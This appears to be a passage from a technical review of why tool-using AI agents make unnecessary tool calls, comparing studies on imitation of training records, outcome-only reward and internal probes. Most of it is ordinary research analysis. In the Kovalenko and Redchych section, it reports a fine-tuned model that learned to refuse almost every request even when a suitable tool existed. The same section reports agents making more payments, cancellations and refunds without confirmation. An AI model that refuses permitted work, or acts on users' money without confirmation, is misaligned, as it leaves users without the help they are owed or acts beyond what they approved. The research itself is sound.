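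Xie and colleagues counted excess searches directly by taking the questions that six models had answered correctly and making each model answer after fewer searches. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% more than needed, but only about one unnecessary search for every four questions. The method also identifies unnecessary searches only in hindsight, after the answers have been checked.

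The proportion of unnecessary calls can be much higher in agents built for searching. *SAAS* (2026) tracked one such agent during training with an outcome-only reward and found that searches made after it had enough evidence eventually approached half of its total searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that, among six agents, those that repeated their queries more tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83. Six agents are too few to show whether repetition causes failure or whether weaker agents repeat themselves because they are failing.

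### When the result makes no difference

Agents that work with images provide the most detailed evidence that agents can learn to call tools without learning to use the results. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies two of them, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to crop, enlarge or measure an image and then read the output. In one example, an agent asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph writes code that only displays the same photograph again, then answers. A model without tools gets the answer right at the first attempt.

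Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two alternatives on 15 benchmarks covering real-world images, text recognition, charts and mathematics. One was the same agent, instructed to reason in text and write no code. The other, the Pure-Text Reasoner, was a model whose agent training included no tool calls. To make it, they took 53,000 visual examples from DeepEyesV2's SFT data, had another model rewrite the solutions without tool steps, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the result. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The Pure-Text Reasoner is an inexact control because the rewritten solutions came from a different model than the originals and the reinforcement learning used fewer examples.

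Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. The alternatives together had two chances at each problem. The benchmark results imply that the same agent without tools solved about 85% of these problems for DeepEyesV2 and about 91% for Thyme.

The overlap leaves out problems that an agent solves only without tools. In 9.3% of the problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it was right and the tool-free version was wrong. In 9.4%, the reverse was true. The calls did not improve accuracy overall, though some of the differences in each direction may be due to chance.

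A judge model also classified the tool calls in these runs. By its ratings, DeepEyesV2's calls most often confirmed what the agent had already concluded, except on real-world images, where most calls failed or contributed nothing. Even on the problems where a call was rated as providing new, correct information that the agent then used, the tool-free version had solved 59.7%.

#### Keeping only the call or only its result

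Guo and colleagues tested what the agents relied on by editing recorded runs and having the agent give its final answer again. The call-only version kept the call and its code but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. The result-only version removed the call and kept the result. The table gives DeepEyesV2's scores in per cent on six of the 15 benchmarks, including those with the largest differences.

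| Benchmark | Normal tool use | No tools | Call only | Result only | Pure-Text Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (real-world images) | 41.5 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 42.2 |
| OCRBench (text recognition) | 81.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 88.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2 | 48.6 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 51.6 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8 | 43.1 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 46.3 |
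| DynaMath (mathematics) | 57.6 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 56.8 |

If an agent calls a tool because it lacks information, an empty result should make it perform worse. On ChartQA, DeepEyesV2 lost only one percentage point when the result was empty, which is within the variation between repeated runs. It still scored higher than it did without tools, so any benefit from the call on ChartQA came from writing it rather than from the tool's output.

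On all three mathematics benchmarks in the table, DeepEyesV2 scored lower when given a result without a call (the result-only condition) than with no tools. The result is unlikely to have made the problems harder, so a better explanation is that the agent has learned to answer after a particular sequence of text that begins with a call, and does badly when that sequence is broken. If so, the agent depends more on the presence of the call than on the information in the result.

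Leaving out such a call can lower the agent's chance of success, so the call is not strictly superfluous. The agent's dependence on these calls is still wasteful, because the Pure-Text Reasoner makes no calls and does about as well or better on five of these six benchmarks.

The code in a call can also contain reasoning. An agent that writes out a calculation in Python has already set up the problem and may be able to work out the answer without running the code. If it succeeds even when the tool returns an empty result, the output wasn't the source of the success, but writing the call may still have helped. On MathVerse, however, removing the output lowered the score by four points.

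Thyme appears to do the opposite. Its pattern of right and wrong answers stayed closest to normal when the researchers kept only the tool's result, which suggests that it relies on that result. The two agents probably differ mainly because they call tools at different rates. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on 28,144 problems, nearly every one in the test, so almost every run contained a call for the researchers to edit, and the agent had little practice answering without one. Thyme called a tool on only 804 problems, or about 3%.

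Most of Thyme's runs therefore had nothing to edit, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it uses results. On charts, for example, it called a tool on 16 of about 7,500 problems, yet around 4% of its answers changed between right and wrong in both versions. Editing 16 runs can't explain that many changes, so nearly all of them must be ordinary variation. Result-only runs led by more than one percentage point only in text recognition, where Thyme made half of its calls. Thyme's 96.0% overlap has the same weakness, because it mostly compares runs without a call to other runs without a call.

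Other agents do need their tools. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), an image agent scored 33.4% on a benchmark that requires searching when it had cropping and search tools, and 4.3% without them. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models worked through long symbolic calculations by running code. When they could see the history of earlier calls but could not run more code, they got the next step right at most 0.4% of the time.

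DeepEyesV2 was trained first on recorded tool use and then with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two stages, so their results show that the model acquired a habit but not which stage produced it.

### Calls worth making even when the model may know

A fact that a model learned from its training data may no longer be true. Qian and colleagues give the head of Apple as an example of a fact that changes slowly and the company's newest chip as one that changes fast. Even a slowly changing fact can be out of date, and the model cannot detect this from memory alone. On questions that mix the two kinds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47% to 65% with about one tool call per question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses only questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model it tested answered fewer than 2% correctly.

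The same study found that models can answer up to 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test of web research, without any tools. That figure counts a question as solved if one of four attempts is right. A guess that is right one time in four needs checking, so many searches that confirm what a model suspected are reasonable. But when the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, six models often abandoned correct guesses because they found no confirmation. They solved 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% when they didn't search at all.

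As models improve, they need to search less to answer questions about settled knowledge. *MagTrace* (2026) tests whether agents can work out the magnetic structure of materials from the scientific literature. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, an agent that searched the literature clearly did better than the same model answering from memory. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the searching agent's lead was too small to be certain. An agent trained on an older model's recorded runs could therefore learn to make searches it does not need.

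Users may also want a source they can check. A model may be able to give the date of a court ruling without searching, but it has to find the ruling to link to it or quote it accurately. In that case the search is part of the task, and measures that score only the final answer wrongly count it as overuse.

High stakes also justify more searching. Xie and colleagues note that a quick answer may be enough in casual conversation, while medical diagnosis can justify a longer search and legal research requires exhaustive coverage. The rule that a check is worthwhile when $p \times L > c$ gives a rough threshold. At their typical price of $5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs half a cent. If a model is right 98% of the time and a search would correct half of its errors, $p$ is 1%, and the search is worth its fee when a wrong answer costs more than 50 cents. But if searching also turns 1% of answers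 from right to wrong, the gain disappears, however high the stakes.

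## Testing whether the training records cause the habit

The most direct way to test whether a student copies a useless call is to plant one in the recorded runs. Suppose a developer has 2,000 successful coding runs that each end with a passing test and a submission. The developer copies these runs and adds to each copy one rerun of the same tests on the unchanged code, with the real output. Two students are trained from the same base model with the same settings, one on the original runs and the other on the modified runs. Both then attempt new tasks in the same scaffold, with a prompt that doesn't mention rerunning tests.

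The added call is useless by design. Apart from chance, any difference in how often the students rerun passing tests comes from the records. The developer should also count reruns in the base model. If the base model reruns passing tests in 5% of its runs, the student of the original records in 10%, and the student of the altered records in 60%, then training on the original records added 5 percentage points and the useless call added another 50.

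Adding the rerun to only a quarter or half of the records would show whether the student reproduces the rate in the records. Adding it only to records of easy tasks would show whether the student learns when the teacher makes the call or makes it at the average rate on all tasks.

None of the six studies in this section runs this experiment, but they show how strongly the training records affect the number of calls. One study has nearly everything needed to run it.

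### Students trained on runs with more calls

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tool calls in the training records. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to use the tools Zoom, which enlarges part of an image, and Code, which runs Python.

Each student learned from 2,000 trajectories: 750 with Zoom, 750 with Code and 500 with no tool, which were the same for every student. The tool-using runs contained one call in the Low set, two or three in the Medium set and at least four in the High set, where the average was 5.02. The sets were close in size, with an average of 804 (Low), 863 (Medium) and 931 (High) tokens per trajectory for the student to reproduce.

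The students then answered 6,431 questions about images, charts and mathematics, once with tools and once without. With tools, they could make up to eight calls, and the prompt included an instruction to use tools only when genuinely helpful. The table also gives the results after reinforcement learning. Calls per question is the share of questions on which the student used a tool, multiplied by the average number of calls on those questions.

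| Records | Stage | Questions with a call | Calls when using tools | Calls per question | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | After SFT | 67.72% | 1.21 | 0.82 | 59.34% | 59.65% | −0.31 |
| Medium | After SFT | 58.50% | 3.98 | 2.33 | 47.43% | 62.14% | −14.71 |
| High | After SFT | 50.60% | 5.59 | 2.83 | 43.45% | 63.52% | −20.07 |
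| Low | After reinforcement learning | 75.04% | 1.32 | 0.99 | 67.67% | 67.66% | +0.02 |
| Medium | After reinforcement learning | 20.82% | 3.03 | 0.63 | 67.66% | 70.56% | −2.90 |
| High | After reinforcement learning | 5.38% | 6.32 | 0.34 | 66.24% | 68.90% | −2.66 |

After SFT, the High student made more than three times as many calls per question as the Low student. Both started from the same base model and used the same prompt and tools, so the training records must have caused nearly all of this gap. Hu and colleagues did not count the base model's calls, so their results don't show how many calls training added to each student.

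The students did not just copy the number of calls in their records. The Medium student averaged 3.98 calls when it used a tool, although none of its records had more than three. This could happen if the agent treats each call as a cue to make another. But the same student began at about 2.4 calls on the questions for reinforcement learning, so the number also depends on the questions or on how the model generates its answers.

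Many of the High student's tool calls hurt its accuracy. It was the most accurate of the three students without tools but the least accurate with them. Its accuracy fell most on V\*Bench, a test of visual search, from 79.58% without tools to 26.70% with them. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, tools made almost no difference. The student may have failed some questions because it ran out of calls or tokens before it could answer.

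These results don't show that the calls in the High records were useless. The teachers may have made four or more calls because the questions required them, and the three sets may contain different questions. The sets also differ in how much the teachers wrote before each call, which averaged 623 tokens in Low, 302 in Medium and 161 in High. The High student may therefore have learned to make many calls, to make them with little thought, or both.

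### When reinforcement learning removes the calls

All three students then went through the same outcome-only reinforcement learning, with the same questions in the same order. They finished with similar accuracy, but their ranking by number of tool calls reversed. The student trained on the records with the most calls now made the fewest calls per question. When it did use a tool on the test questions, it still made more than six calls.

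After reinforcement learning, a model may therefore show few signs of the records it imitated. Someone who examined only the finished High agent would see it make a call on about one question in 19 and might conclude that its records contained few calls.

Hu and colleagues derive an equation for when the share of runs with a call rises or falls. They consider one question and assume that training changes the probability $p$ of each possible run according to its reward $R$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

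$$\frac{dp}{dt} = (R - A)\,p$$

Here $A$ is the model's average accuracy on the question. Correct runs become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Let $I$ be the share of runs with at least one call, $C$ the accuracy of those runs and $D$ the accuracy of runs without a call. Adding up the changes for all runs with a call gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(C - A)$$

Since $A = IC + (1-I)D$, this becomes

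$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1 - I)\,(C - D)$$

Calls become more common if runs with a call succeed more often than runs without one, and less common if the reverse is true. The number of calls has no effect of its own.

A rough calculation shows why the High student gave up its tools. Suppose that when it made no call, it was as accurate as it had been without tools, about 63.5%. Its overall accuracy with tools was 43.45%, so it must have been right on only about 24% of the questions where it made a call. The same calculation gives 37% for Medium and 59% for Low. For Low, calling and not calling were almost equally successful. These estimates are crude because the students chose which questions to use tools on.

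The equation also applies to other ways of dividing the runs, such as by whether the agent reran passing tests. If the rerun never changes the outcome, then $C = D$ and the rerun rate stays at the level learned through imitation. In this simplified model, outcome-only reinforcement learning removes harmful calls but does not change the rate of useless, harmless ones.

The Low student may be an example. After reinforcement learning, it made a call on three quarters of the questions, yet having tools improved its average accuracy by only 0.02 points. Tools raised its accuracy by 4.8 points on CharXiv, which has questions about scientific charts, but lowered it by 3.4 points on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. So some of its calls were useful, but it often made calls that didn't help.

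In other settings, reinforcement learning preserves frequent calls. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics with Python. They made three training sets from 45,000 successful runs: one with at most one call per run, one with at most five, and one with at least nine. Throughout reinforcement learning, the model trained on each set kept call patterns close to those in its training runs. The model trained on runs with at least nine calls became the most accurate, and the one trained on runs with at most one call was the least accurate.

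In a separate comparison, the same base model drifted towards very few calls when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but kept calling often when it first imitated all 45,000 runs. The frequent calls therefore came from the records there too, but they may well have been useful. Python can do long calculations that a small model gets wrong, so runs with calls may have succeeded more often. If they did, the equation predicts that the model will keep making calls.

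In *ASTER*, the set of runs with at least nine calls contains 4,000 runs, while the set with at most one call contains 22,000. The runs with more calls probably also come from harder problems. These differences make it unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from the calls themselves.

### Reasoning before each call

Hu and colleagues tested whether the short reasoning in the High records was part of the problem by selecting the High trajectories with the most reasoning per call. One selection kept 720 trajectories, which contained half of the original training tokens, and another kept 320, which contained a quarter. They repeated the smaller sets during training so that every student saw about the same total number of tokens, then applied the same reinforcement learning.

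| Records chosen from the High set | Accuracy with tools after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 66.24% |
| Most reasoning per call, half of the tokens | 67.92% |
| Most reasoning per call, a quarter of the tokens | 69.75% |
| Random choice, a quarter of the tokens | 66.67% |
| Random choice with a similar mix of sources, tools, call counts and lengths, a quarter of the tokens | 68.39% |
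| Most reasoning in total, a quarter of the tokens | 65.15% |
| The half-size selection, with about half of each passage before a call removed | 65.85% |

The filter raised accuracy by 3.5 points, but training on a random selection with a similar mix of records produced more than half of that gain. The remaining 1.36 points could be partly chance. When Hu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the accuracy of models trained on the full High set had a standard deviation of 1.08 points. With every seed, the model trained on the filtered set was more accurate than the one trained on the full set, by about two points on average.

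Shortening the reasoning in the records is a more direct test because the tasks, calls and results stay the same. This lowered accuracy by about two points. But the student model trained on the shortened records for four passes instead of two, so it also trained on each call twice as many times.

The filter did more to improve how well the student used tools than to reduce how much it used them. The smallest selection still averaged 4.82 calls per tool-using run, close to the original 5.02. In a longer training run, the full-set student began reinforcement learning with a call on 59.8% of questions, and the filtered student with a call on 58.5%. Reasoning length therefore had little effect on how often the students used tools after imitation.

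Filtering the training records may have affected which tool calls remained after reinforcement learning. After 64 updates, the full-set student made a call on 0.12% of questions and the filtered student on 19.10%. In the main experiment, which had 32 updates, having tools lowered the full-set student's accuracy by 2.66 points and raised the filtered student's by 1.18. The filtered student may have kept making calls because its calls were better reasoned and therefore more useful.

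Hu and colleagues also used a judge model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to rate whether the first call in a run was justified, given only the information available to the student at the time. After SFT, 31.2% of the High student's first calls on MathVista and 28.1% on WeMath were rated as justified. Most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/32, so each sample probably contained about 32 runs, and the margin of error is roughly 16 points. Even so, the ratings suggest that most of these first calls were unnecessary.

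The judge did not rate the calls in the training records. If the teachers' first calls were equally poor, the student may have copied useless calls. If the teachers' calls were mostly justified, the student learned to call a tool without learning when one was needed.

### Longer search records

*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared short and long training records for web search. The records were successful runs by OpenAI's o3 on difficult synthetic questions. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on runs with fewer than 10 calls and another on runs with at least 10. They tested both models with a 32,000-token context limit and required an answer even when a model reached it.

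| Benchmark | Calls in the training runs | Calls per question | Accuracy | Runs that filled the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Fewer than 10 | 8.8 | 2.8% | 5% |
| BrowseComp | At least 10 | 37.1 | 7.1% | 80% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | Fewer than 10 | 4.0 | 5.9% | 3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | At least 10 | 33.1 | 15.6% | 71% |
| WebWalkerQA | Fewer than 10 | 5.6 | 36.2% | 2% |
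| WebWalkerQA | At least 10 | 24.1 | 47.2% | 33% |

Longer records increased the number of calls four- to eightfold and also raised accuracy. Each additional correct answer took about 168 extra calls on WebWalkerQA and 658 on BrowseComp. Not counting tokens, 658 calls cost about $3.30 at half a cent per search, which could be a good price for a hard question.

Harder training questions probably explain part of the difference. Both students answered the same test questions, but dividing the training runs by call count also divides them by difficulty, because o3 tends to need more calls on harder questions. *InfoAgent* also treats the number of calls as a sign of difficulty. The student trained on the long runs may have learned to persist after a failed search and to combine clues, which would raise both calls and accuracy. To separate persistence from waste, a researcher could train one student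 on short successful runs and another on long successful runs of the same questions.

The long-run student also seems to have learned little about stopping. On BrowseComp it filled its context in 80% of runs. Most of those questions were still unsolved, so continuing was often reasonable. The WebWalkerQA results are stronger evidence of unnecessary calls. The short-run student solved 36.2% of those questions with an average of 5.6 calls. The long-run student must have solved many of the same questions, but it averaged 24.1 calls.

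In another comparison in the same study, a student that first imitated o3's runs repeated the same search query less often than one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The imitating student made about two to three times as many calls, but it learned to vary its queries. An agent can therefore make more calls in total while a smaller share of them are useless.

*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured models before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its results show how many calls training added. In some training runs, the agent proposed a wrong answer, a verifier found the mistake and the agent tried again. Every training run ends with the verifier correctly confirming the answer, so the final check never finds an error.

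| Model | Benchmark | Calls before SFT | Calls after SFT | Accuracy before SFT | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 4.31 | 12.40 | 44.73% | 41.21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SimpleQA | 4.17 | 11.46 | 41.02% | 49.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 2.95 | 9.23 | 51.95% | 46.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA | 3.24 | 11.09 | 51.56% | 50.39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HotpotQA | 3.57 | 13.43 | 62.89% | 68.75% |
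| Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleQA | 3.76 | 10.82 | 65.43% | 76.17% |

All three models made about three to four times as many calls after training. The 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate on both benchmarks, but the 7-billion-parameter model became less accurate on both while making six to eight more calls per question. The smaller model may have copied the length of the runs without being able to use what it found. The training changed other behaviour too, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that every extra call was useless.

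When He and colleagues increased the share of training runs with several attempts at an answer, the students called tools more often, but their accuracy did not always improve. This comes close to varying only the number of extra calls in the training records, but the added runs also taught the students to recognise and correct mistakes.

On HotpotQA, most runs had about three calls before SFT. After SFT, the most common number was 10, and some runs reached 50. Reinforcement learning then reduced the number of calls, with runs concentrated between five and eight. He and colleagues describe this as a move from overuse to strategic use. Their reward also penalized very long output and gave repeated answers a lower score, so the drop doesn't show what a reward for correct answers alone would do.

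### Records without examples of restraint

Useless calls can also come from records that never show an agent choosing not to call a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) demonstrate this with Qwen3-4B in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*. They trained the model on about 15,000 public examples of tool use and about 6,000 runs in a simulated office with a calendar, mailbox and task list, then tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

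The researchers changed the training records and counted how often the model answered without calling a function. In 240 of the test prompts, none of the available functions fits the request, so any call is useless. Another 400 simple prompts need a call.

| Training records | No call when none was useful (of 240) | No call when one was needed (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 213 | 0 |
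| Original mix | 230 | 374 |
| Refusals removed | 180 | 0 |
| Refusals removed, with tasks added where the necessary tool is missing | 180 | 0 |
| Refusals removed, with examples added where similar tools don't fit | 215 | 0 |

The original public data contained hundreds of runs with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". The student learned to refuse almost everything, even when it had a suitable tool. Kovalenko and Redchych removed the refusals, and the student went back to making calls when it needed them. But every remaining public example contained a call, and the student's rate of correctly declining was 75.0%, compared with 88.8% for the base model.

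The student's new mistakes commonly involved calling a tool that was similar to the one it needed but unsuitable. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it called a tool that calculates the internal rate. It could see the functions, so it had the information to decline, but none of its training records showed an agent leaving such a tool alone.

Adding tasks in which the necessary tool was missing did not help on these prompts. The rate of correct declines rose to 89.6% after 1,500 public examples, about 7% of the full training set, were replaced with requests for which the available tools were on the right topic but could not do the job. The base model wrote the answers to these requests, so the new records largely preserved its existing tendency to avoid unnecessary calls.

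This is the best evidence in any of these studies that training records cause useless calls. The base model and training method stayed the same, the researchers measured the base model, and the calls they counted could not have helped. But the student learned to make a call every time by training on generally suitable calls, not by copying useless ones from a teacher.

The effect also varies between models. Removing the refusals lowered Qwen3-1.7B's rate of correct declines from 81.2% to 35.4% but left Falcon3-3B's at about 34%. Each result comes from one training run, and none of the models has more than 4 billion parameters. Adding the examples also increased the number of payments, cancellations and refunds the student made without confirmation, from 24 to 64 in a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools.

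### A coding agent and its teacher

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model whose runs it was trained on. SWE-agent-LM-32B started as Qwen2.5-32B. Oderinwale sorted the actions of ten agents into types, such as reading a file, editing or running a test, and compared how often each agent used each type on SWE-bench issues.

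The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are two agents' distributions of actions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, then

$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the agents use every action equally often and 1 if they have no actions in common.

| Agents compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
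| Teacher and student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of the same model family | 0.518 |
| The same model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

The student resembles its teacher about twice as closely as models from one family resemble each other. The teacher and student also share their most distinctive pair of actions, running a test right after creating a file. This pair was 9.7 times as common in the teacher's runs as in a baseline, and 6.0 times as common in the student's runs.

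Oderinwale did not measure Qwen2.5-32B before training it on the teacher's runs, so the student may already have had some of these habits. Both agents also ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. If its prompt recommends writing a script to reproduce a bug and then running it, both agents would create a file and test it even if the student had learned nothing from the teacher.

The scaffold is probably not the whole explanation, because five other agents in SWE-agent had different distinctive pairs, though those agents may have used other versions of its prompt and tools. Running Qwen2.5-32B in the student's exact scaffold would settle much of this. With only one teacher and one student, it is also unclear whether other students would resemble their teachers as closely.

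The student's actions were less varied than its teacher's, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower. An agent that uses its preceding actions as a cue might become more repetitive in this way. Wen and colleagues' test for such cues could check whether the student relies on them.

Even if the student copied the pair, running a new test usually isn't wasteful. Measuring the divergence between two sets of actions can show that agents work alike, but not whether a test was useful.

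### Copied frequency and copied uselessness

These studies make a strong case that students copy how often their teachers call tools. The effect appears with image tools, Python and web search, and is often large. It is still unclear whether students also copy calls that were useless for the teacher, because nobody established that the imitated calls were unnecessary.

| Study | Number of calls varied in the records | Same tasks in the compared records | Base model's calls measured | Imitated calls known to be useless |
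|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | Yes | Not established | No | No |
| *ASTER* | Yes | No | Only after reinforcement learning | No |
| *InfoAgent* | Yes | No | Only after reinforcement learning | No |
| *WebSeer* | Yes, through the mix of runs | Not established | Yes | No |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | No, only examples of declining | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Oderinwale | No | Does not apply | No | No |

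A student model that makes too many tool calls may have copied useless calls from its training records, or it may have copied useful calls and made them where they weren't needed. Deleting useless calls from the records would help only in the first case. In the second, the student would need examples of an agent that could call a tool and rightly doesn't.

Students probably copy useless calls too, because SFT trains on them like any other call. Ritual calls should be the easiest to learn. A useless call that the teacher makes only occasionally is harder to predict, so a student might reproduce it less reliably. These predictions are based on how training works, and the size of the effect is unknown.

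Kovalenko and Redchych already have most of what they would need to test whether the training records cause the habit. For each office task, their software generates an efficient run and a wasteful one that reaches the same goal. On the test tasks, the wasteful runs average 4.52 calls and the efficient ones 2.11. The extra calls include looking up a value that the user has already given, opening details that the agent never uses and rereading data after a change. The software confirms that removing these calls does not change the final result.

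They trained students to imitate only the efficient runs. In the unfamiliar shop, the students made 0.63 excess calls per task, compared with 0.86 for the base model, so imitating efficient runs can make an agent more efficient. They did not compare these students with one trained to imitate wasteful runs of the same tasks. Training one of their models takes about ten hours on a single graphics processor.

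## Ruling out other causes of the same calls

An agent that imitates recorded runs can make unnecessary tool calls, but the same calls can also result from its rewards, prompt or tools, or from misjudging what it knows. Each explanation predicts a different change in the agent's behaviour when a developer alters one part of the set-up.

### Misjudged knowledge

A model that underestimates its knowledge will use tools for questions it could have answered alone. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng and colleagues tested this by having each model answer the GSM8K and AIME mathematics problems 1,024 times without tools, then eight times with a Python interpreter. They sorted the problems into 11 groups by the share of answers the model got right without tools.

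The number of Python calls stayed roughly flat as unaided accuracy rose, though it would have fallen if models called Python when they needed it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems that they solved less than 20% of the time. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems where its unaided accuracy was between 20% and 40%, and lowered its accuracy on problems where its unaided accuracy was above about 80%.

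Zeng and colleagues measured what the models could do, but not what the models believed they could do. Their results therefore don't establish their conclusion that models misjudge the limits of their knowledge. A model that called Python out of habit, without assessing itself, would produce the same flat line. Some of the groups are also very small, and one has five problems or fewer.

A better test would compare the model's tool calls with its own estimate of its chances of succeeding without them. If misjudgement causes the unnecessary calls, the model should make more calls when its estimate is lower, even if the estimate is wrong. If the cause is a habit copied from the recorded runs, the frequency of calls should not depend on the estimate.

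Some models' decisions to search don't seem to depend on the question. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-3.1 never searched before describing a subject and Llama-3.2-3B always did, although in hindsight the best search rates were 51% and 57%, respectively. A model that only misestimated which subjects it could describe without searching would probably still search for some and not others. Rates of 0% and 100% look more like fixed rules, which could come from training or from the format in which each model receives its tools.

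### What the model's internal state contains

Sun and colleagues looked inside the model for the missing judgement about when a tool is needed. They wrote 15 types of task at three levels of difficulty. Arithmetic tasks ranged from adding 20 and 20 to calculations with numbers in the trillions, and factual questions ranged from the capital of France to details of invented places. A task counted as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They recorded the model's hidden state, the numbers it computes internally while reading the prompt, just before it began to write, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the model needed a tool.

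The usual score for such a probe is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on 2,250 new tasks.

The wording of the tasks may explain part of the probes' high scores, since very large numbers are easy to recognise. The probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.96 when only tasks of the same difficulty were compared, though they could have been detecting the type of task. On six sets of ordinary search questions, where the wording reveals less, probes for Qwen3-4B scored between 0.64 and 0.84. The internal signal is therefore useful but much less exact on realistic questions.

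Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers, which were generally better than the models' own statements at predicting whether a tool was needed. The classifiers were less reliable at predicting whether a tool would improve the answer. A model may contain information about whether it can answer alone but none about whether a search would help.

If a model has information that it can do a task without a tool but calls the tool anyway, the main problem is that its training or prompt has failed to connect that information to the action, not that it lacks information about its limits. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Imitation could leave this gap because training a student to reproduce a teacher's calls does little to link them to the student's own uncertainty. A reward that ignores the number of calls could also leave it. A probe shows only that a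 researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it, but models did make fewer calls when Sun and colleagues began the models' replies with a sentence based on the probe's prediction.

Training on records that use tools selectively did not reliably reduce the total number of calls. Sun and colleagues trained three models on their own runs, with direct answers for tasks they could solve without tools and tool calls for the rest. Total calls fell by 18% for Qwen3-1.7B but rose by 1% for Qwen3-4B and 2% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 6,000 examples instead of 900, Qwen3-4B made 0.998 calls per task, compared with 0.941 before training. The models may have made fewer calls on easy tasks and more on hard ones, which these totals would not show. Even so, a developer can't assume that training on selective records will make a model call tools selectively.

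### Rewards that ignore the number of calls

Zeng and colleagues' other explanation is outcome-only reward. They start from the condition under which a call is worth making:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{tool}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no tool}) > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a correct answer, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost of using the tool, and $\lambda$ is the weight that training gives to cost. Outcome-only reward sets $\lambda$ to zero, so any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies a call. Misjudging its own knowledge makes a model estimate the left side wrongly. A model that judged its knowledge correctly would avoid calls that lower its accuracy even with $\lambda$ at zero, so the zero weight on cost cannot by itself explain the harmful calls on easy problems.

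To see the effect of the reward, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs and then with outcome-only reinforcement learning. The model averaged about 1.4 calls per problem before either stage. During reinforcement learning, its calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Imitation therefore seems to have added less than one call per problem, and reinforcement learning more than four. This division is rough, because the figures come from separate evaluations and reinforcement learning may have amplified a pattern that imitation introduced.

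*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* also reports a 65% increase in calls, which its introduction describes as happening over the course of training. But the figure matches the gap on easy GSM8K problems between the models trained by reinforcement learning and the open models. ReTool-32B accounts for almost all of that gap.

Many of the calls that Qwen2.5-7B added during reinforcement learning were probably useful, since its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 and from 2.9% to 23.3% on AIME 2025. Zeng and colleagues argue that the final number of calls was excessive because it exceeded the most the model had needed for correct answers before this training. But the trained model could solve harder problems, which may require more calls.

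Their follow-up experiment is more convincing. They continued the training but deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct run. Across GSM8K and the two AIME sets, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 50.8%. After this further training, the model could do without most of its calls. The earlier lack of a penalty is therefore a plausible reason the calls had persisted, although a penalty would also discourage calls that began as a copied habit.

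Outcome-only reward did not increase calls on every benchmark. After both training stages, Qwen2.5-32B made more than twice as many calls on AIME as before, but its calls on the easier GSM8K problems fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

### How the same reward can remove calls

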